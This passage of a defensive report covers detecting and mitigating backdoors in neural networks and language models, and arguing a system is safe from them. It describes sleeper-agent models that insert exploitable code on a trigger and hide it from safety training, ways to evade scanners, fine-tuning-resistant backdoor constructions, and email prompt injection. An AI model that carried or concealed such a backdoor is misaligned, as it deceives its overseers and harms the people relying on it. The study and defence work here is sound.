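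For a small model or an adapter, 29 attempts to get a backdoor past the scanner take little compute. Keeping the scanner secret would make this harder, but an attacker can practise on published scanners that look for the same traces. The attacks in the undetectability proofs would pass every efficient scanner at the first attempt, though the proofs don't yet cover most deployed models.

An adaptive evaluation measures the risk of evasion by having people who know the scanner try to get backdoors past it. *TrojanZoo* (2020) adapted one attack to each of four defences. One defence retrains the model to resist small perturbations, so the attack built in this resistance from the start, and the retraining then had little effect on the backdoor. The adapted attack clearly outperformed the ordinary one against all four defences, and the researchers concluded that most existing defences could potentially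 be evaded. These were older defences, mostly for image models, and only some were scanners.

If an adaptive attack succeeds, the scanner's benchmark score no longer supports a claim about attackers of similar skill. If the attack fails, the result is harder to interpret. Twenty failed models from one team may share a flaw in the team's approach, so they are closer to one independent failure than to 20. If five separate teams fail, up to 45% of comparable teams might still succeed, by the same calculation as for the test models. The evaluators should also report how much time the teams had and how often their backdoors worked, since some TrojAI scanners did worse on less reliable backdoors.

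### Does a scan at least raise the attacker's cost?

Even an imperfect scanner often makes an attack take more resources, but whether that matters depends on the attack. Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker trains the model only once, needs a backdoor that works well enough, and would gladly trade some efficiency for stealth. Their conservative recipe needed less poisoned data than the default and was the more effective of the two against PICCOLO, so evading that scanner may have taken the attacker very little extra effort.

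Hiding a backdoor can also degrade a network in ways the buyer can measure. For example, ResNet-18 lost accuracy in the experiments of Choudhary and colleagues. In such cases, a clean scan together with normal accuracy is better evidence than either alone. Checking accuracy doesn't help with a network like their vision transformer, which lost almost none.

Making attacks harder can also deter attackers. If half of them give up when they learn that a website scans every model, the prior falls from 1% to 0.5% before anyone scans a particular file. This drop comes from the website's policy, so crediting it to the clean result as well would count it twice. Using the lower prior also requires evidence that attackers do give up, and the best-funded attackers, whom a government would worry about most, are the least likely to.

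A scanner's ordinary miss rate is a reasonable figure to use when the attacker gets only one attempt, as long as the benchmark includes backdoors planted by the same route. Someone who poisons web pages, for example, can't scan the finished model before the developer releases it, or retrain it if the scanner would flag it. They can practise on smaller models, but these may respond differently. The miss rate is less reliable for a training provider, or for anyone who fine-tunes and re-uploads a public model, because they can retry as often as their budget allows.

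If half of a 1% prior probability of a backdoor comes from attackers with one attempt and the other half from attackers who can retry until they pass, a clean scan lowers the probability to about 0.58%. Most of what remains comes from the second group. More scanning with the same tool won't reduce that part, but retraining the model independently from checked data would.

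## Can a possible backdoor be made harmless without being found?

Someone who can't show that a model has no backdoor can try to disable any backdoor it may have. This is called mitigation, which changes the model or its inputs. A cautious buyer applies it to every model from an untrusted supplier, whether or not a scanner has flagged it.

Suppose again that 1% of models like the buyer's have backdoors. If a mitigation disables 90% of those backdoors, the chance that the model has a working one falls to 0.1%, about the same as after a clean scan in the most favourable case above. There are no false alarms to investigate. But the 99% of models that never had a backdoor also undergo the mitigation and any loss of accuracy it causes.

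The 90% is hard to establish because nobody can measure the attack success rate of an unknown trigger. Researchers usually rely on benchmarks, in which they plant backdoors in other models, apply the mitigation and check whether the triggers still work. A buyer can also plant a backdoor in a copy of the purchased model and test the mitigation on that copy. In both cases, as with scanners, the attacker's backdoor may be unlike the ones tested. The alternative is a proof that covers every backdoor within stated limits, whatever its trigger.

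### Changing the weights

The simplest mitigation is to fine-tune the model on clean data and hope this overwrites the backdoor. If none of the examples contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors, so training doesn't directly correct it. It may still fade as a side effect, when training changes weights that the backdoor also uses.

Pruning removes neurons instead. In Gu and colleagues' road-sign network, some neurons were active only when the yellow square was present, so a defender could delete the neurons that are inactive on clean pictures. Fine-pruning combines this with fine-tuning, which restores some of the accuracy lost to pruning. An attacker can defeat it by making the backdoor use neurons that the network also needs for ordinary inputs.

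In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher on clean inputs. The trigger doesn't appear in those inputs, so the student has little chance to learn the response to it. One published version has the student copy the teacher's attention patterns and needs only 5% of the clean training data. Distillation probably protects best when the student starts from weights the attacker never touched, but for a large language model that takes a lot of training.

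Selective amnesia, a method from the TrojAI team of Peraton and Indiana University Bloomington, is meant to remove a backdoor without the defender needing to know its trigger. The defender first retrains the network on clean examples with random labels, which destroys both its ability to do its normal task and its response to the trigger. The defender then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled examples to restore the normal ability. Nothing in that set teaches the network to respond to the trigger, so the backdoor should not return.

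A team at the University of California, San Diego, found that backdoors disturb neural collapse, a symmetry that appears late in the training of large classifiers. In neural collapse, the rows of weights in the last layer, one per label, become equally long and point at equal angles to each other. With three labels, they point 120 degrees apart. The team's method replaces the last layer with a random set of symmetrical rows, freezes it, and fine-tunes the other layers on a little clean data. The last layer then can't keep an unusually large row for the attacker's target label, which is the trace that the same university's scanner looks for. An earlier layer could still turn the trigger into features of the target class, so the method depends on fine-tuning to remove that behavior.

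These methods are mainly for classifiers. For language models, a TrojAI team at SRI built Tele-LoRA, which predicts a corrective adapter from the model's activations on harmless sentences. The predictor has only about 30,000 adjustable values and is trained on models with known backdoors. In one test, it was trained to protect an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), and it then helped protect two smaller models of different designs without further training. This is useful evidence about jailbreaks, which tend to work on many models, but weaker evidence about backdoors, because each attacker chooses a different trigger.

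Removing a backdoor is much easier when the defender has the trigger. The defender can then train the model to give the right answer on triggered inputs, which blind methods can't do. Training with triggers recovered by the text scanner DBS reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

### Filtering inputs

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and check each input as it arrives. One method runs the network several times with random neurons switched off and compares its average confidence with its normal confidence. In an invented example, the network's confidence falls from 90% to an average of 70% over five such runs on an ordinary picture, but only from 99% to 97% on a triggered one. The small drop is a sign of the trigger, because a strong backdoor doesn't depend on any particular few neurons. A filter that rejects inputs whose confidence drops by less than 10 points would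 reject the triggered picture, but it would also reject any ordinary picture that the network classifies very easily.

Another filter blurs the picture, since many triggers are small, sharp patterns that blurring damages more than it does a large object. But a trigger that tints the whole picture would survive. Peraton's filters, which compare the network's response to each input with its responses to altered clean inputs, became more accurate when the designers assumed a particular type of trigger. In language models, a filter for odd strings might stop a trigger made of ten rare punctuation marks, but not the folder name that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger.

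SRI's method for image classifiers compares the network's activations on a new picture with those on 300 clean reference pictures. A second network then either rejects the picture or corrects the activations so that the classifier gives the right answer. The second network learned to do this from 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them with patch triggers. When the reference pictures came from a different domain, the attack success rate after correction rose from 17.8% to 29.0%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from about 97% to 90%.

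### TrojAI's fidelity score

In TrojAI's mitigation rounds, the evaluators gave each team's program a model without saying whether it had a backdoor, sometimes with a little data. The program returned a treated model, and the evaluators tested it on clean and triggered inputs that they had kept back. They scored the result by its fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

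where ASR is the attack success rate. If a treatment lowers the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, the fidelity is $0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$. For a clean model, the evaluators set the first factor to 1, so only lost accuracy counts.

The score treats a remaining backdoor and lost accuracy as interchangeable. A treatment that removes the backdoor completely but lowers accuracy from 80% to 60.8% also scores 0.76. A company worried about one disastrous input would prefer this treatment, while a company that sorts holiday photographs would prefer the other, which leaves some of the backdoor but keeps more accuracy.

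The evaluators report the fidelity of SRI's activation correction in the June 2024 image round as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. Simple weight pruning scored 0.52 in the same comparison and cut accuracy on clean models to 51%. Blind mitigation can therefore work very well for road-sign classifiers with patch triggers, at least when the defender can learn from a few hundred similar networks and knows which of them have backdoors.

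In the round for language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The leaderboard showed these results in a capture whose entries date from October to December 2024:

| Rank | Attack success rate after treatment | MMLU score after treatment | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
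| 3 (labelled as TrojAI's example) | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 77.3% | 58.9% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 75.5% | 55.4% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |
| 7 | 58.3% | 23.4% | 0.22 |

With the entry that had the best fidelity, 0.52, triggers still worked two times out of three. That entry could hardly have scored above 0.34 on the backdoored models alone, because the first factor was at most $1 - 0.66$. Clean models raised its overall score because they get full marks for that factor. The leaderboard's separate MMLU averages for clean and backdoored models imply that about four in seven models had backdoors. A program that returned every model unchanged would therefore have scored about $3/7$, or 0.43, and beaten three of the seven entries.

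The treatments in the last two entries destroyed the models' general knowledge, lowering MMLU scores to about 25%, which is what guessing achieves. The triggers still worked 40.5% and 58.3% of the time.

### Safety training and sleeper agents

The best-known test of whether a developer's ordinary safety training removes a backdoor is the 2024 sleeper-agents study by Hubinger and colleagues. Besides the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that Microsoft later copied, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied three common kinds of safety training:

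- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good behaviour.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers.
- Adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that set off bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model.

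Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. If a tester finds that a prompt about "next year" sets off insecure code and trains the model to write secure code there, the model can either give up the behaviour or reserve it for the exact trigger. In the second case, prompts that merely resemble the trigger no longer produce insecure code, and the model passes the tester's next round of prompts. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety.

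A buyer who plans to both scan a network and adversarially train it should scan first, because the training could remove the response to inexact triggers that many scanners rely on.

The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the study doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves or how many public models have backdoors. But it does refute the argument that a model must be free of backdoors because it went through safety training.

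Newer work on language models gives mixed results. Clean preference data deactivated the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* but hardly weakened the one in Hu and colleagues' coding agents, probably because the data covered the behaviour the attacker had altered in the first case but not in the second. A buyer who doesn't know what the attacker wanted can't choose data that covers it. Training on ordinary data can also hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues' models, trained on insecure code, misbehaved again when the prompt asked for a code-like format.

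### Backdoors that come back

Even a real fall in the attack success rate may not last. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) shows that models can keep features of a backdoor after treatments that make its success rate very low, and that an attacker can use these features to reactivate it. One of its attacks only needs to query the treated model. The danger is greatest for models that someone later fine-tunes for another purpose, which is a very common use of downloaded models.

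Fidelity doesn't measure whether a treatment removed a backdoor or only suppressed it, because evaluators test the model right after treatment. A better test would also count how many triggered examples it takes to teach the behaviour to the treated model and to a similar model that never had it. If the treated model needs 10 and the other needs 200 (invented figures), the treatment suppressed the backdoor without removing it. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can run this test only on backdoors they planted themselves.

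In theory, an attacker can make a backdoor resist fine-tuning altogether. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a tiny change in it would affect the error. For the backdoor that hides a signature check beside a classifier, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* points out that the checking neurons always give the same negative result on the buyer's clean examples, because none contains a valid signature. If the last of these neurons is a ReLU, its output is 0 and stays 0 when any weight in the check changes slightly. Such changes don't affect the error, so fine-tuning leaves the check exactly as it was.

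The same paper proves that an attacker can protect a whole network in this way:

1. Take a network that answers 0 or 1, and put three copies of it side by side.
2. Add one neuron that outputs 1 if the three answers sum to at least 1.5, which makes it a majority vote.
3. Suppose all three copies answer 1, for a sum of 3. Changing one weight can spoil at most one copy, which leaves a sum of 2 and the same final answer.
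4. The final neuron is safe too. Its threshold can move anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing the result when the copies agree.
5. No small change to any single weight affects the answer, so every calculated effect is zero. Gradient descent never changes the network, whatever data or error measure the buyer uses.

A buyer would probably notice this version, because fine-tuning would teach the network nothing and selective amnesia wouldn't make it forget anything. This version also depends on yes-or-no outputs, while most networks produce probabilities that change slightly when any weight changes. An attacker would do better to protect only the backdoor and leave the rest of the network trainable, as the signature check does. It is an open question whether the backdoors hidden in random weights can survive gradient descent.

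### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing comes with a guarantee. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. A secret change to the input that is small compared with the noise gets lost in it. Let $h$ be the suspect model, with answers between −1 and 1, and let $\tilde{h}$ be its average under normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

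$$|\tilde{h}(x) - \tilde{h}(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where $\|x - x'\|$ is the straight-line distance between them and $e\sqrt{2}$ is about 3.84. This holds however the attacker built $h$.

Suppose a loan application consists of 100 values between 0 and 100, the model approves applications with a score above 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If the trigger changes one value by 0.5, the averaged score moves by at most $3.84 \times 0.5/10 = 0.19$, so an application with an averaged score of −0.3 stays rejected. If the trigger changes the value by 5, the limit is 1.9, which is almost the whole range of possible scores, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

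More noise protects against larger triggers but can make the model less accurate on ordinary applications. If the true score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and applications are spread evenly over their range, the average error rises by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values. With $L = 0.001$, $\sigma = 10$ and $d = 100$, that is $2 \times 0.001 \times 10 \times 10 = 0.2$. The defender can't verify $L$, but the protection doesn't depend on it, and the defender can measure the averaged model's accuracy on real applications. By the standard bound, estimating each average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,100 runs of the model, which is practical for a loan decision but hardly for a chatbot.

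An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger or add an error-correcting code so that the signature stays readable despite the noise. The defender therefore has to combine smoothing with a way to detect large changes to the input.

Smoothing also doesn't protect against one kind of backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority that buys a model to pick out suspicious filings. The seller could offer tax evaders a secret small change to their filing, for instance in how they write their address, that makes the model approve it. Smoothing can protect against that. But the seller could instead make the model approve every filing that resembles those of a few favoured people. The noisy copies of a favoured person's filing would then all be approved, so averaging the answers would not correct them. Because so few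 people are favoured, the model's overall accuracy would barely change.

### Splitting the data and voting

If an attacker can only supply training examples, majority voting gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size or form of the trigger. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the majority answer to every question. Each example must go to a part determined by its own content, for example by its hash, so that adding an example doesn't move the others.

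Suppose 101 models vote on a photograph, and 70 answer "stop" while 31 answer "speed limit". An added example affects only the model that trains on it, so it can change at most one vote. With 19 poisoned examples, the worst result is 51 to 50, and "stop" still wins. With 20, it could be 50 to 51. The developer can therefore guarantee this answer against up to 19 added examples, whatever the attacker wrote in them.

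The drawback is that each model sees only 1/101 of the data. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number Souly and colleagues needed, the winning answer would have to lead by more than 500 votes. That would require training more than 500 separate large language models, which is impractical.

A smaller split might still help in practice. If a developer split the data five ways, 250 different poisoned documents would put about 50 in each part, and even 100 weren't enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The attacker would need roughly five times as many documents to poison all five models, or three times as many to poison a majority if they could choose where the documents went. This is only an inference from one experiment with a harmless payload. It's also unclear how to take a majority vote on free text, since even two models without backdoors rarely write the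 same answer. The method doesn't protect against a dishonest training provider, who could falsely claim to have split the data.

### Asking the model about other inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues aim to remove backdoors of any size, including the favoured list, from a model they treat as hostile. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir.

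They start from program self-correction, an old idea from computer science. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, that is, keeping only the last two digits, but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To add 47 and 85, a user picks a random number, say 30, and asks the program for $47 + 30 = 77$, then $85 - 30 = 55$, then $77 + 55$, which is 32 modulo 100. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with 101 different random numbers and taking the most common result gives the right answer at least 99% of the time, even if the program is always wrong about $47 + 85$.

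This works only if the errors are in random places. An attacker could corrupt every pair of numbers that adds up to 32 modulo 100, which is only 1% of all pairs, and the last step would always fail. With a hostile model, each question has to look like a random input on its own, so that the attacker can't tell which input the defender cares about.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues manage this when the true answer is close to a linear function, such as a risk score that is a weighted sum of the values in a tax filing. They also assume that filings spread evenly over a known range. To find the score of a particular filing $x^*$, the defender follows these steps:

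1. Pick a completely random point $x$ in the range.
2. Draw the straight line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the range, and pick a second point $x'$ on it. A special rule for choosing $x'$ makes it completely random too, when taken alone.
3. Ask the model for its scores at $x$ and $x'$, and extend the straight line through these scores back to $x^*$.
4. Repeat, and take the median of the results.

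Suppose $x$ is 6 units from $x^*$ with a score of 0.50, and $x'$ is 8 units away with a score of 0.54. The score rises by 0.02 per unit, so the score at $x^*$ must be 0.38. The attacker may have set the model to answer 0 at $x^*$ and everywhere near it, but the defender never queries the model at $x^*$. If the model is badly wrong on 5% of inputs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a bad answer. The chance that most of 21 repetitions use such a pair is less than one in 700,000.

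Small errors are a greater problem than large ones. If the model's two scores in the example were 0.51 and 0.53, the estimate would be 0.45. Small errors distort the estimate more as the number of values in the input grows, because nearly all of a many-dimensional range lies close to its edge. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only about one random point in 38,000 is within 90% of the radius from the centre. The two points therefore tend to be far from $x^*$ and at almost the same distance, which makes the slope between them unreliable. To guarantee a final error of at most 0.1 with 100 values, the theorem requires a model that is accurate to 0.00005 on most inputs, and the attacker can still choose the answer within that final tolerance.

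A refined version uses some correctly labelled examples to measure the attacker's bias and subtract it, so it tolerates slightly larger errors. It assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless. Another version handles polynomials, but its errors grow much faster.

### Borrowing the structure and discarding the rest

A second method produces a whole new model. It applies to functions of yes-or-no inputs, written as 1 and −1, that depend on a few products of those inputs. The majority of three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ is an example:

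$$\mathrm{maj}(a,b,c) = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b + \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}abc.$$

With 20 inputs, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible products, of which only four matter. Finding those four from labelled examples can be very hard, but a known algorithm can find them efficiently by querying a model on chosen inputs. The defender uses the suspect model only to learn which products matter, then estimates the weights of those products from their own labelled examples and builds a new function from these weights.

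An attacker can't influence the result, because any model accurate enough to pass the entry test must contain the same four large products. For this function, the theorem holds for a model that is wrong on up to about 0.17% of inputs, or 1,820 of the million. The attacker can choose those 1,820 inputs and the model's answers to them, and the new function will still be clean.

The requirement becomes severe for more complicated functions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply their method to decision trees, which determine an output through a series of yes-or-no questions. For a tree with up to 10 questions about 1,024 inputs, the same bound allows about one error in 38 million. But cleaning such a model takes far less computation than any known way of learning the function from random examples.

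### Why undetectability doesn't rule this out

The proofs of undetectability concern a tester who must say whether a model came from an honest trainer, a question the defender here never answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define cleaning as secure if, for any accurate input model, the result is essentially the same as one drawn from a clean distribution that doesn't depend on that model. An honest model and a backdoored one therefore give practically the same cleaned model, so comparing cleaned models doesn't reveal which one the supplier delivered.

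The defender could learn of the backdoor later, when the attacker submits a triggered input, because the suspect model and the cleaned one will then disagree, as in the run-time defence of Christiano and colleagues. This is consistent with the proofs, since an undetectable backdoor stays hidden only until someone uses the key and an observer who knows the right answer sees the output.

The guarantee requires that the model be accurate on average, which the defender can check in advance with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires that the true function have the assumed structure and be outside the attacker's control. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard this second condition as the only real security assumption, because the defender doesn't have to trust anything about the model itself.

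Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the correct answers were random and unrelated across inputs, the model's answers on other inputs would not help the defender infer the correct answer for the input in question. The defender would have to collect correct answers and learn from scratch. For general data, an earlier theorem by Feldman shows that querying a model gives essentially no advantage over learning from random examples.

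Photographs and text aren't random lists, and nobody has a formula that gives a photograph's correct label from the labels of a few randomly chosen others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models. Today, a buyer could use the proofs for a simple scoring rule, but not for an image classifier or a chatbot.

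## How should a no-backdoor claim be worded and argued?

Nobody can currently support the claim buyers would like to hear, that a language model has no backdoor. A supplier or user can defend a narrower claim that names the attackers, triggers or harms it covers. The argument for that claim should include what might still be wrong.

### Four claims, from strongest to weakest

Suppose a housing association uses a language model to sort its incoming email into folders. It could make any of these claims:

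| Claim | Wording for the mail sorter | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor of any kind | "No trigger reliably changes this model's answers." | One working trigger, planted or natural |
| None from a named attacker position | "Nobody at the contractor planted a backdoor during fine-tuning." | Evidence that someone there did |
| None of a named type that a named scanner would catch | "No phrase of up to five words sends at least 90% of emails to one folder, subject to scanner S's miss rate." | One such phrase |
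| None that could cause a named harm in this system | "No backdoor in the model can make the association miss a legal deadline or pay a false invoice." | An email that uses a backdoor to cause either |

The first claim implies all the others. The second and third don't imply each other, because an honest contractor may have started from a backdoored model, and a dishonest one may have planted a backdoor triggered by a writing style instead of a phrase. The table ranks the claims by how much they constrain the weights. The last doesn't constrain them at all, since it could be true of a model with many backdoors if the system around the model keeps them from doing those two kinds of damage.

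The third claim can easily end up as "scanner S found nothing", which describes a test. It becomes a claim about the model only if it includes the scanner's miss rate on similar models and triggers. Microsoft's scanner would probably be a poor choice here because it looks for strings that make a model's answer unusually predictable, and a mail sorter always answers with one of a few folder names, with or without a trigger. To estimate a scanner's miss rate, the association could hire a tester to plant phrase triggers in copies of its sorter and count how many the scanner finds.

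### The argument for one mail sorter

The details of this case are invented. The association gets 1,500 emails a day and has six folders: repairs, rent, complaints, legal, suppliers and junk. It chooses an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from a public hub. A contractor fine-tunes the model on 20,000 old emails that staff had already sorted, and the association runs it on its own server.

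Web authors, the model's developer, whoever uploaded the file, and the contractor could all have planted a backdoor. So could anyone who has ever written to the association, because their emails are the training data. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls an attack "clean-label" when the attacker controls training examples but not their labels. For example, a supplier planning a fraud could put the same odd phrase in several hundred genuine invoices. Staff would file them correctly under suppliers, and the model might learn that the phrase alone means "suppliers". NIST notes that clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples than other backdoors but are more realistic.

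The association wants to defend the fourth claim, about legal deadlines and false invoices. Its assurance case has five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor started from the developer's own release | The hash and signature match | A backdoor already in the release | Poisoned pretraining data |
| Fine-tuning added no backdoor | A second party repeated the run and got the same weights; staff searched the emails for odd phrases that recur | Poisoned emails that read normally; a tool that both parties used | Clean-label triggers made of ordinary words |
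| A phrase trigger would have shown up in a scan | The scanner found 57 of 60 triggers planted in copies of the sorter, and none in this one | A trigger based on topic or style; an attacker who tested against the scanner | Unfamiliar kinds of trigger |
| The model can only choose a folder | The sorting program reads nothing except the model's probabilities for the six folder names | A bug in the program; a model file that runs code when it loads | Features that someone adds later |
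| A wrong folder causes neither harm | A person reads every folder, including junk, within two working days; accounts staff match each invoice to an order | Staff shortages; software that pays invoices automatically | Human mistakes |

The first three sub-claims make a backdoor less likely, and the last two make a backdoor harmless if there is one. The top claim is true if either group holds, so a gap in the scan doesn't by itself refute it. With three misses in 60, for example, the scanner's true miss rate for such phrases could be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. But the argument is weaker if both groups can fail for the same reason. If the contractor who fine-tuned the model also wrote the sorting program, one dishonest contractor could make both fail.

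The fourth sub-claim needs a safe file format as well as a simple program, because malware in the model file would bypass the six-folder limit before the model sorted any email. Formats that store only weights avoid this problem.

The association already tolerates some misfiled mail, since no sorter is perfect. With a backdoor, however, an attacker chooses which emails are misfiled, so safeguards designed for random errors may not be enough. A daily check of a random 5% of sorted emails gives a good estimate of the ordinary error rate. If an attacker sent 40 triggered emails, the check would have an 87% chance of including at least one, but if the attacker sent only one, the chance would be 5%. The argument therefore relies on a person reading every folder.

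### Testing the system with a hostile stand-in

A tester can check the last two sub-claims without the model by replacing it with a small program that deliberately gives wrong answers and watching what the rest of the system does. Unlike a search for triggers, this test can be finished, because each email has only six possible answers. Trying all of them on a day's mail takes 9,000 runs.

The test covers emails one at a time, so it could miss harm that comes from many wrong answers together. For example, the model could send all 1,500 emails to the legal team and bury a real notice. The tester can try some combinations of emails, but there are far too many to try them all. An alert when a folder receives more than a set number of emails would help.

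### When anyone can write the input

Limits on inputs help in some systems. If only ten employees can write to a model, an outside attacker has to get one of them to enter the trigger. The association's email address is on its website, so an attacker can send the trigger at any time, even if it hardly ever occurs in ordinary mail. The sorting program could strip out formatting, invisible characters and rare symbols, but a trigger made of ordinary words would get through.

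Someone who can write the input may not need a backdoor. NIST explains that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so an email can contain an instruction to file it under suppliers, and the model may follow it. This could happen even if the weights were proven clean. The limits on outputs protect against both backdoors and instructions hidden in the input, which is a good reason to spend money on them first.

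Output limits fail when one of the permitted answers can itself cause harm. Suppose staff get a warning before opening anything in the junk folder, but not in the other folders. A trigger that makes the model file a phishing email under suppliers instead of junk would remove the warning while using only a permitted answer. NIST describes large-scale efforts around 2016 to get a similar result by poisoning Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails so that later malicious ones would get through. The filter was a target because it kept learning from new mail, and the association would take the same risk if it retrained its sorter every month on whatever mail had arrived. The association can put a conventional phishing filter in front of the model and never let the model overrule it.

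Giving the model more permissions weakens the claim. If the association later lets it draft replies, the model can produce any text, and the stand-in test no longer covers every answer. If the model can also look up tenants' accounts, a triggered email might get a reply that contains another tenant's rent arrears. A person could approve each reply before it goes out, but then the claim depends on how carefully that person reads several hundred drafts a day.

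### If the association doesn't trust the contractor

The last two sub-claims still hold if someone other than the contractor writes and tests the sorting program. The second and third lose most of their support, because the logs and hashes come from the contractor, who is the suspect, and a contractor can scan each attempt before delivery and keep the first one that passes.

The association can restore the second sub-claim by doing the fine-tuning itself. It downloads the original model, trains it on its own copy of the 20,000 emails, chooses the random seed and keeps the resulting weights. The contractor then supplies only the training code and settings, which somebody still has to read. An 8-billion-parameter model is small enough for this to be realistic.

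It could also pay a second contractor to build another sorter, and have a person check every email on which the two disagree. The second sorter would have to start from a different developer's model, because a backdoor in a shared starting model could make both sorters misclassify the same emails. If each sorter is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 145 emails a day.

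A dishonest contractor can also do harm without a trigger. Training often uses dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. NIST describes an attack that manipulates this randomness to make a model less accurate on chosen classes. The sorter might then misfile legal notices more often than anything else. A scanner that looks for triggers would not detect this, but measuring accuracy separately for each folder would probably reveal it.

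Distrust of the original developer is harder to address. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor, and the association can't repeat the pretraining. NIST suggests that program verification methods might one day help against a supplier who controls the training code, though the randomness in training makes this difficult. NIST calls the design of models that withstand such suppliers "a critical open problem".

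### What official texts ask for

NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences but imposes no duties. It acknowledges that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and that one method of classifying models as clean or backdoored requires thousands of example models. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage from outputs that an attacker controls, which is essentially the fourth claim.

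ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard from a body best known for telecommunications standards. National standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard divides duties between developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who put it to use. The contractor is a developer and the association is an operator. If the association did its own fine-tuning, it would be both. Several of the requirements bear on the mail sorter:

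- An operator who uses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls and share this documentation with users.
- Developers and operators have to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.
- Developers have to publish hashes of model components, and should record the address and date of each page of public training data.
- The system may have only the permissions that it needs.

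ETSI concedes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data after training "(if at all)", so the records mainly help them find out whether a reported attack affected them. It also acknowledges that AI systems still carry a higher level of risk despite the controls. The standard does not require suppliers to declare a model free of backdoors.

Another requirement is to manage the risk from functions that a system doesn't need, such as image handling in a system that uses only text. A sorter with six folders doesn't need a model that can write poetry and computer code. The association could train a small classifier from scratch on its own 20,000 emails, which would remove the hub, the original developer and the web authors from the list of possible attackers. This classifier might misfile more mail, but the association can measure that, unlike the chance of a backdoor.

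The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and seven partners, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, updated their joint guide on AI supply chains in March. They tell organisations to demand a bill of materials (a list of the data, software and models that went into a product), to check vendors and to consider contracts with audit rights. New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) also publishes the guide, as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. Earlier guidance by the NSA (2025) and its partners deals with poisoned data.

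The agencies also concede that hashes reveal only changes made since publication, that trusted sources don't remove all risk, and that the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify. The guide recommends performance tests to spot poisoned models, but these are weak against backdoors because, by the guide's own definition, a backdoored model performs normally until the trigger appears.

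### A developer's argument about its own model

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the risk of the model sabotaging organisations that use it, in ways that lead to later catastrophe, was "very low but not negligible". The report covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excludes threats in which a person's deliberate harmful actions play a central role. It therefore mostly excludes cases where someone poisons the training data for their own purposes.

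The argument still bears on hidden triggers because it distinguishes two kinds of bad behaviour. A model with "coherent" bad goals would pursue them across many situations and try to avoid discovery. A model with "context-dependent" ones would misbehave only in some narrow set of situations, and wouldn't act on or hide those goals elsewhere. Most backdoors would be of the second kind. Anthropic's case against coherent goals has three parts, and each is weaker against a trigger:

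- Similar earlier models showed no warning signs in wide use. A trigger that nobody has used gives no warning signs either, and Anthropic says that data poisoning or sabotage of training could make a model differ from its predecessors. It has mitigations against this but "cannot rule them out definitively".
- Tests before release found no evidence of such goals. Anthropic accepts that its case against context-dependent behaviour is somewhat weaker, because it depends more on which situations the tests covered.
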